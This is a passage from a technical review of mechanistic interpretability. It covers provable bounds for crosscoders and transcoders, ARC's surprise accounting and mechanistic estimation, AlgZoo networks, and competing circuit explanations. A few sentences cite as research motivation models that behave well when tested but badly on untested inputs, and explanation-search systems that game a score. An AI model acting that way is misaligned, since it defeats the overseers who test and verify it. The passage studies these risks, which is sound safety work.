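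They did find that training can reduce the interactions. When they penalised the crosscoder for contributions from non-dominant features, the dominant feature's share rose to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Raising the share to 80% increased the reconstruction error by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by about 25%. When they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in the second layer, a moderately penalised crosscoder retained 63% of the performance that its full reconstruction had recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. In an automatic test, the features were about as easy to label as before.

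These percentages are relative to the crosscoder's own reconstruction, which is imperfect. In the second layer, the strongly penalised crosscoder recovered only about half as much of the model's performance as the ordinary one. A penalty can therefore make an explanation easier to verify but a worse account of the model. The moderate penalty did little harm, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that it makes a bound for the whole model feasible.

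It is also unclear how much computation such a proof would save on larger models. The proof has to bound the interactions between pairs of features, which takes roughly one run of the model per pair. The 1,536 features used here form over a million pairs. The training data contain 2.1 million stories of many tokens each, so the proof would still be shorter than brute force. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and Gross told Filan early in the project that a crosscoder might save nothing.

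### Certifying a readable replacement

Researchers usually check how well a sparse autoencoder or transcoder matches the model by averaging the error over ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff instead ask how large the error can get anywhere in a set of inputs. Earlier work on provable circuit search, such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, focused on vision models.

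Let H be a set of activations around those for a given sentence, chosen to include the activations for reworded versions of it. A transcoder T is δ-equivalent to the MLP it replaces if, for every h in H,

|MLP(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate.

For a sparse autoencoder, the corresponding difference is between h and its reconstruction. Because H is continuous, sampling cannot establish the condition. Ladner and Althoff use a neural network verifier, which bounds the output over the whole set by enclosing each non-linear function between straight lines.

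They apply the verifier to the difference between the two networks, so that behaviour the networks share cancels. Suppose the verifier shows that, for x between −1 and 1, the MLP's output is within 0.1 of 2x and the transcoder's is within 0.1 of 1.9x. If we bound each output separately, we can only conclude that the gap between them is at most 2.1 + 2.0 = 4.1. If we subtract first, the difference is within 0.2 of 0.1x, so the gap is at most 0.3.

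The verifier gives an upper limit for δ, and a search for the worst input gives a lower limit, so the true value lies between them. On GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff found that δ was substantial in every layer. For a typical sentence, the verifier certified the layer 1 autoencoder to within 1 unit, but rewording the sentence can change the model's own activations by about as much. δ was larger in later layers and generally for transcoders. The lower limits rose along with the upper ones, so the trend isn't just due to a weakness of the verifier. But δ is an absolute distance, and part of the rise could reflect larger activations in later layers.

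Next they retrained the layer-6 autoencoder using a loss that takes the whole set into account. This verification-aware training reduced the certified limit on δ by about 90%, and the new autoencoder used 81% fewer active features. Rewording a sentence could still change many of its most active features. Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2, because its predictions also change when a sentence is reworded. δ-equivalence doesn't guarantee stable features, because a replacement can closely match an unstable model. It also doesn't guarantee that the replacement has a feature for everything that matters.

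These guarantees each cover one layer. Ladner and Althoff construct H for each layer from activations observed there, because carrying a set of inputs through the whole model makes the limits too loose. They propose to link the layers by proving that every output of one block lies inside the set certified for the next. For the layer-6 autoencoder, the certified set would have to be about five times larger for this to work. Even then, the result would guarantee only that the replacement matches the model, not that the model performs well.

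### Is proof too strict a standard?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study of finding the largest number, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, proof is too strict a standard, because it must cover every way parts of a network could interact, even those that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Proving that something has no structure is also notoriously hard. The digits of π look random, and mathematicians expect a tenth of them to be 0, but nobody has proved it. ARC prefers estimates that assume no further structure until someone points it out.

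Gross agrees with much of this. He calls compact proofs "even more pessimistic" than causal scrubbing and says that current interpretability research does very badly by their standard. He doesn't expect compact proofs for large models as currently deployed. He thinks they might be possible where the stakes are high enough for developers to retrain a model to fit the explanation, for instance by suppressing its noise. The guarantee would then apply to the retrained model rather than the original.

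The max-of-K results support ARC's objection to using a bound to grade explanations. The mean+diff trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the model or the account of how it finds the largest number. The trick does require knowing which parts of the model barely vary, as Gross and colleagues could point out, but this is knowledge about the noise, and few people would say that someone who lacked it had misunderstood how the model works. A loose bound can mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found a computationally efficient way to rule out unlikely combinations of small errors.

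The case for proof is stronger when the concern is a rare but disastrous output. An average over sampled inputs can easily miss such an output, whereas a proof that divides the inputs into cases can give any case as much weight as we like. Filan asked how a guarantee about performance on training data would help. Gross suggested proving a claim about all inputs up to some length, for example that a second, trusted model would never classify the output as dangerous. These bounds would be much harder to obtain, and the guarantee would only be as good as the second model's classifications. Proofs are also useful when an AI system searches for explanations automatically. A system that optimises for a score may find ways to raise it without explaining anything, but a valid bound on performance is hard to fake.

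Sampling may offer a compromise between the two positions. Filan suggested checking a random sample of the entries in a matrix of leftover noise instead of bounding all of them, and Gross was interested in trying it. He thinks a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing, but would also account for the amount of computation required. Researchers would prove what they can about the parts of the network they understand, and use sampling or default assumptions for the rest.

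## Estimating behaviour from an explanation and counting the surprise that remains

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to replace the worst case in a proof with a best guess. A proof had to allow for a total of 100 from the 10,000 small numbers with no pattern in their signs, but a sensible guess is 0, give or take 1. ARC calls such a guess, together with the reasoning behind it, a "heuristic explanation", though it has more recently preferred the term "mechanistic estimate".

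### Assuming that parts are unrelated until someone shows otherwise

The guess relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection between them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) imagines a program that flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one output in a million. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is

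10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

It would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one such output, but only about three million to estimate the three separate rates.

Unlike a proof, this estimate is open to revision. If someone notices that the third condition holds whenever the second does, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹², a million times higher, even though the original arithmetic was correct. An overlooked connection can make an estimate badly wrong without warning. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching for structure so thoroughly that the estimate stops changing.

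ARC points out that interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they explain one curve detector by its connection to an earlier one, they assume that no other neuron cancels the signal, because nobody has found one that does. ARC also heuristically estimated the max-of-K transformer's accuracy. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds did.

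An estimate is mechanistic if it deduces the model's behaviour from its structure and does not generalise from sampled outputs. For example, suppose a network reads 20 bits, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 observed outputs as 1 but keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, so it returns 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist, but the estimator may not return 1 until it has that explanation. ARC imposes this restriction, which seems perverse for an ordinary function, because it is concerned about models that behave well on every input anyone tests but badly on some untested ones.

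### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC measures the quality of an explanation by surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term measures how unlikely the facts cited in the explanation were to turn out as they did. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given those facts. The sum resembles a two-part code, except that its first term measures the improbability of the cited facts rather than the length of a statement.

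ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half feeds all eight through a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The bottom half does the same with its own gates, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input, so the 256 outputs carry 256 bits of surprise.

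A simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. This carries 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each output now carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. The 256 outputs carry about 106.25 bits, which brings the total with the explanation to about 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also have a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs, counting the two connections into the final gate. Exactly one connection in each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs has a NOT gate, while in each of the other seven pairs, either both do or neither does. Each pair could have matched or differed, so the pattern carries 15 bits.

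Because of this pattern, the two halves start with opposite values. Their outputs stay opposite where an AND gate in one half is paired with an OR gate in the other, but the relationship disappears on average where the paired gates are of the same type. If we assume the gates are random, the correlation between the halves therefore shrinks from −1 to −1/2, −1/4 and finally −1/8. This raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The outputs now carry 91.17 bits, and the total is 107.17.

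Every AND in one half is paired with an OR in the other. There are seven pairs, so this adds another 7 bits. The bottom half is the negation of the top half, because NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B). A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
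| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The OR gate and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All of this and the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, yet the final explanation depends on it. A search that kept only findings with an immediate benefit could easily discard the pattern.

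The last explanation is also a proof, but ARC does not require explanations to be proofs. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, ARC expects that nobody can do better than treating the output as random.

We can judge whether 23 bits is the minimum by looking at how the circuit was made. Its designer chose the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half, and joined them with an OR gate. A circuit of this shape with random gates would fit that pattern with probability 2⁻²³. The designer therefore applied 23 bits of optimisation, and the explanation accounts for all of it. ARC generalises this by defining a model as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation used to select the model. Once an explanation meets this standard, researchers have a reason to stop looking for a better one. If a network has memorised unrelated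 facts, for instance, a lookup table may be the best explanation.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* applied this standard to trained networks. AlgZoo is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent longest on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. Each number x updates the network's state h according to

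new h = ReLU(W × old h + v × x),

and a third set of weights converts the final state into a logit for each position. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The smallest network that ARC analyses has two neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and has to find the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand. At each step, each neuron takes the other's old value and subtracts its own, then the first neuron adds the new number and the second subtracts it. If the network reads 3 and then 5, its state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0). If it reads 3 and then 1, its state goes from (3, 0) to (0, 2). The neuron that is active at the end therefore shows which number was smaller.

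The trained network comes close to this. The difference between its two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six wedges of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four of the wedges, the network answers correctly as long as the right one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, x₀ and x₁ can be nearly equal, so a₀ and a₁ must be nearly equal too. They agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network's boundary between the two answers is slightly tilted. This tilt implies an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

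ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four entries of W is larger or smaller than 1 in size, carry 14 bits.
- Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four wedges carries 4 bits.
- The two near-equalities carry 11 bits each, or 22 in total.

This makes 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal. However, ARC inferred that amount from the same coefficients that appear in the explanation and did not measure it separately, so the match is weaker evidence than it was for the circuit, whose designer knew how it had been made.

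The 32-parameter network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would already take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC's accuracy estimates are about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network, though with less confidence than for the smaller one. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so in a much deeper network the checks would take far more bits than the weights contain, and the weights set an upper limit on the optimisation.

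ARC does not understand the 432-parameter network, which has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It did work out from the weights what five of the neurons approximately compute. The table shows their values after the network has read 3, 7 and 5:

| Neuron | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 7 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that, or 0 | 0 |
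| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 2 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the second-latest number | 0 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the third-latest number | 2 |

Each maximum also includes 0, in case all the numbers are negative. Neurons 6 and 1 are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. Here, leaving out the 7 lowers the maximum from 7 to 5, so 7 is the largest number and 5 is the second-largest. ARC hand-built a network using ten such features, and it is right 99% of the time.

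These features look like a good start on an explanation, and ARC derived them from the weights rather than from correlations. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC cannot match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built network. It has also not accounted for its approximation errors, which grow as the neurons become more complex. Most importantly, nothing in the analysis predicts the 95.3% figure, and the 99% figure is the accuracy of a different network.

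### Has anyone met the challenge?

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically, with a squared error no larger than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. The method has to meet this standard on average over versions of the network with noise added to their weights, so one lucky guess is not enough.

Keane, a reader on the forum LessWrong, found that the network is right 100% of the time when every number except the two largest is replaced with zero. Keane also noted that once we know which neurons are active at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear. This is a useful simplification, but it doesn't estimate the network's accuracy, and Keane was unsure whether the answer followed the brief.

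After returning to lead ARC in mid-2026, Paul Christiano said in the discussion of his announcement, *Returning to ARC*, that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone". One commenter replied that they had already calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, and that the result matched the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. This doesn't show that anyone has met the challenge, because the code is private and the commenter did not compare error with computation. The match is also suspicious, because even a perfect calculation would usually match a sampled figure this closely only if the sample contained tens of billions of inputs. The calculation may have used the same inputs as the sample.

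### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC's challenge uses a second measure, squared error against compute, which is easier to apply than surprise accounting. If we run a network on N random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, so doubling the compute halves the error. A mechanistic estimate is worthwhile on this measure if it has a smaller error than sampling for the same compute.

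The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible in a certain sense. In its first version, for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π, at most about as long as θ. Given θ, π and enough computation for N runs, G has to be mechanistic and satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance / N.

ARC points out that this version has a loophole, because π could state the true average. In the final version, the network also receives a second input c. The estimator has to predict the average output for a randomly chosen c, and the bound has to hold on average over c. For a chess program, c might be the starting position and the output might be whether the program wins. There are too many positions for π to list the average output for each one, so it has to contain something useful about how the program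 plays.

The argument for the principle is that any discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, and the presumption of independence gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. A mechanistic estimator needs π to supply the reason for it. Different gates may share inputs, which makes them correlated, and π can include this fact. Alternatively, the output may depend on only ten of the bits, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. Then π identifies the ten bits, and the estimator checks the combinations one by one. If it has time to check only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general rather than beat it.

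The principle doesn't guarantee that anyone can find π. ARC therefore has another version, called "train and explain", in which a second algorithm observes the training process and produces π using roughly as much compute as training the network.

### Estimating random networks with cumulants

The best evidence for the principle so far comes from untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate a particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

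Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a description of a probability distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian (normal) distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Wu and colleagues can calculate exactly how multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants. For non-linear functions such as ReLU, they use polynomial approximations and ignore cumulants above some order K.

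A tiny network shows how this works. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussian inputs. After a ReLU, each has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other, the difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we treat this difference as Gaussian, its mean after another ReLU is √0.682 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329. The true value is 0.282, because the difference is not Gaussian. Including its fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network, a few cumulants give a good estimate because each neuron adds up hundreds of such terms, which makes the total much closer to Gaussian.

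Wu and colleagues could not presume independence everywhere. Two different neurons usually have a small covariance, which shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's covariance with itself (its variance) does not shrink. They therefore separately treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. Without this and one other adjustment, making the network wider no longer reduces the error.

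They prove that their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the width of the network, if the depth is fixed, the non-linear functions are polynomials and the target error is small enough. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when they included cumulants up to the fourth order.

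The advantage is greatest for rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input exceeds a high threshold. Their method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs, and its relative error was below 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. A sample of 5,695 inputs would almost certainly contain no such event. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

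ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be updating the estimator as training changes the weights. That step is likely to be much harder, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important and the estimator would need information about which ones to track. A random network also has no learned structure to explain, so the result supports the presumption of independence where it should hold but does not test whether an explanation can correct it where it fails.

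Depth is a problem even for random networks. ARC opened a contest for better estimation methods in 2026 and predicted that the best ones would be mechanistic. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase from 8 to 32 layers. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling at this depth. This entry runs every network on the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs, so it relies on outputs rather than an analysis of the weights. It shows that ordinary random sampling may be too weak a baseline, though one entry doesn't refute ARC's prediction.

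### What "mechanistic" means, and what counts as a bit

The matching sampling principle requires the estimator to be mechanistic, but ARC has no formal definition of that term. A summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. It cannot do so yet, because the principle itself uses "mechanistic" without formally defining it.

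Michael Winer of ARC offers a working rule for mechanistic estimates: never assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour you have seen. For example, take a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest, and estimate its average over all numbers up to 2³⁰. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 480 pluses and 520 minuses. Sampling gives −40/1,000, or −0.04. For a mechanistic estimate, we assume that the unchecked values average 0 and are unrelated to the checked ones, which gives −40/2³⁰, or about −0.00000004. The mechanistic estimate is much closer. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that the pluses and minuses cancel about as well as coin flips would. The rule settles clear cases like this one, but Winer admits that it does not fully capture what makes an estimate mechanistic.

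Surprise accounting also depends on choices for which ARC has no fixed rule. A sign counts as one bit only if positive and negative were equally likely beforehand. In the circuit example, the explanation with the NOT gates has a total 0.08 bits lower than the one before it, so the order would reverse if the pattern counted as 15.1 bits instead of 15. Someone who tried 1,000 patterns before finding one that fits should arguably add another 10 bits, because with so many tries, one was more likely to fit by luck. These choices would not reverse a large difference, such as the one between 256 bits and 23, but they matter for full understanding, which depends on whether two similar numbers match.

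### Can anyone find the explanations?

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubted that its approach could handle facts learned from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains why the man had that name. An explanation of the model has to take such facts as given. But if researchers can take any learned regularity as given, they might do the same with the model's tendency to behave well when asked to, which is what ARC wants to explain. Requiring the deepest explanation of everything could instead waste computation. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity explains both, and the search for an explanation could then end up rediscovering Newton's theory.

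ARC's replies in 2026 separate the model from the data. Winer accepts sampling as a way to learn about the world, because nobody has optimised the world to look good to the people checking it. The model's processing still needs a mechanistic explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano adds that the explanation has to capture all the structure the model has learned, but not every detail of its behaviour. The estimator can work out finer details given more computation. This division is clearer than ARC's earlier position, but it may be hard to apply, because a model stores facts about the world and ways of using them in the same weights. Winer concedes that ARC has spent very little time on the problem. The problem doesn't arise in AlgZoo, because the distribution of inputs is known exactly.

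Cryptography suggests another limit. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights were obfuscated in this way, nobody could find the explanation by studying the finished network. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. Someone who has only the finished weights would still have no guarantee of finding an explanation, even if a short one exists.

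Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. According to Winer, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimator has to use structure that someone has pointed out, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

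## Choosing between explanations that pass the same tests

Two incompatible explanations of a network can both pass the same test. This is unavoidable if alignment maps are unrestricted, because any algorithm for a task can be made to fit any network that solves it. It also happens with ordinary tests on networks with only six hidden neurons. Researchers then need another reason to prefer one explanation, or an argument that they don't have to choose.

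### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 always gave the right answer.

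They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as true, and AND if we count only those above 1.5. A reading of the whole circuit is valid if each neuron's gate follows from the gates that feed it. The circuits averaged 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

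Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each formula. The tests therefore did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where it is.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

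Some of these counts are probably inflated. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be a smaller circuit plus parts that do nothing. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so there are few cases that could rule out a wrong interpretation. But the 159 alignments had to be minimal in a similar sense, and they still conflict.

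### Different circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar variety in GPT-2 on the name-picking task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every sentence. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

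Those 11 connections were enough to pick the right name on over 90% of sentences, and three of them were enough on 87%. The three form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. Deleting any one of them from the full model hardly changed its accuracy, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no good circuit for the task as a whole but still found good circuits for each order of the names separately.

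The three-connection chain may work by a method that the intact model doesn't use. Wang and colleagues had classed its attention head as one that lowers the scores of names it attends to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head can't attend selectively, so it probably lowers the repeated name's score twice and the other name's score once. That would rank the right name first without any step that detects the repetition.

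A more demanding objective also makes the circuits more alike. With a different search method, the two least similar name-picking circuits shared 6% of their connections when circuits only had to get the names right, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Chen and colleagues think the second search keeps connections that have little to do with the task. They may be right, but the increase also means that some of the variety comes from requiring the circuits to reproduce so little of the model's behaviour.

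In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated text from five language models, using groups of words that differed in frequency. Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with only one group also helped copy words from other groups. The connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

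This result may not hold for other ways of generating circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits that came from different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Counting shared connections cannot settle whether circuits are interchangeable. Running each circuit on the inputs used to find the others is more informative.

Separate sets of neurons can also be parts of a single effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from the first step often made a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". For each question, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common were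 each enough to change it.

The neurons' effects roughly added up, which may explain why separate subsets could each change the answer. If changing the answer takes a total effect of 4 and each of the 12 neurons contributes 1, any four neurons are enough, and the 12 can be divided into three separate groups that each succeed. Separate subsets should then be more common when the model's original preference is weak. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 cases with a weak preference and 4 of 13 with a strong one, although the cutoff between weak and strong was chosen after looking at some of the results.

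### One explanation, several, or a common core

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. If it does, the current tests are not strict enough. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, or to give a causal justification for leaving any out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more node.

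If the purpose is to predict or control the network, several explanations may be acceptable. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Tsui and colleagues go further and try to recover every minimal sufficient set. Their example is a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both mirrored disks fail, or if the processor and either disk fail. Someone who wants to prevent outages needs all four minimal sets: {power}, {disk 1, disk 2}, {disk 1, processor} and {disk 2, processor}.

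Another option is to look for what the explanations share. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a circuit search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This works well if the explanations differ because of the search. If the network itself contains alternative mechanisms, the shared part can be useless, as with the server, where no component belongs to all four sets. A complete list is better in that case, but a list of 45,543 explanations is too long to use.

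### Matrices or cosets?

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them, like a shuffle of five cards, and doing two in a row gives another permutation. The 120 possible permutations form a group called S₅. The network receives two of them, x and y, and has to output xy, the result of doing y first and then x.

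Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation in such a way that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). In their account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer z by

trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹),

where z⁻¹ undoes z and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For example, we could use 5 × 5 matrices that record where each card goes. The trace is then the number of cards that xy and z put in the same place, so it reaches its maximum of 5 only when z = xy. The networks use representations that cannot be broken into smaller ones, but the principle is the same. Nanda and colleagues' trigonometric algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

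As evidence, Chughtai and colleagues showed that two representations accounted for 85% of the variance in the logits and for nearly all of the weights that encode the inputs and outputs. They could also extract ρ(xy) from the hidden neurons. Ablating what they considered noise did not harm the network's performance and often improved it.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it doesn't multiply matrices. In their account, the network checks facts such as whether card 1 ends up in position 5. This happens exactly when the first shuffle moves card 1 to the position that the second shuffle sends to position 5. A neuron can compare these two positions by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to positions 1 to 5, then subtracting one number from the other. If the result is 0, card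 1 ends up in position 5.

ReLU also turns negative results into 0, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. If either neuron is active, card 1 is not in position 5. There are 25 such facts, and together they identify the final order. The permutations that move card 1 to position 5 form a coset, a set obtained by combining every member of a smaller group with one fixed permutation. The networks also use cosets of other groups.

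Stander and colleagues found that the input to nearly every neuron depended almost entirely on cosets, which the matrix account does not predict. They also tested their own account by intervening on the network. If a neuron detects whether two numbers cancel, reversing both signs should preserve accuracy, while reversing only one should destroy it. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with one reversed. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should reduce the loss, because a single neuron can then detect both positive and negative differences. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

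They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They also argued that the logits fit both accounts. A network that adds up facts about where cards end up will give higher logits to answers that agree with xy on many cards, and the trace counts the cards on which they agree.

### A unified account, tested by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. What they had missed was a set of vectors that the representation merely rearranges. For one common representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron belongs to a pair of them, b and b′, and its input is

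bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′,

where a is a vector that all the neurons in the set share. The first term uses entries of the matrix ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It also takes at most five values, because x can only turn b into one of the five vectors, and this is why the input depends on cosets.

There are 25 pairs, so the full set needs at least 25 neurons. The sum of their outputs gives each answer z a score that depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity permutation when z = xy. The account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two four-dimensional representations of this general kind much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common one and ten for the other, which would need 100 neurons.

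Wu and colleagues turned their own unified account and the coset account into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. Each proof constructs an idealised network from the explanation. An input counts as correct if the idealised network's lead for the right answer is larger than any possible difference between the idealised network and the real one. Under the unified account, the lead is the same for every input, so running the idealised network once is enough to find it.

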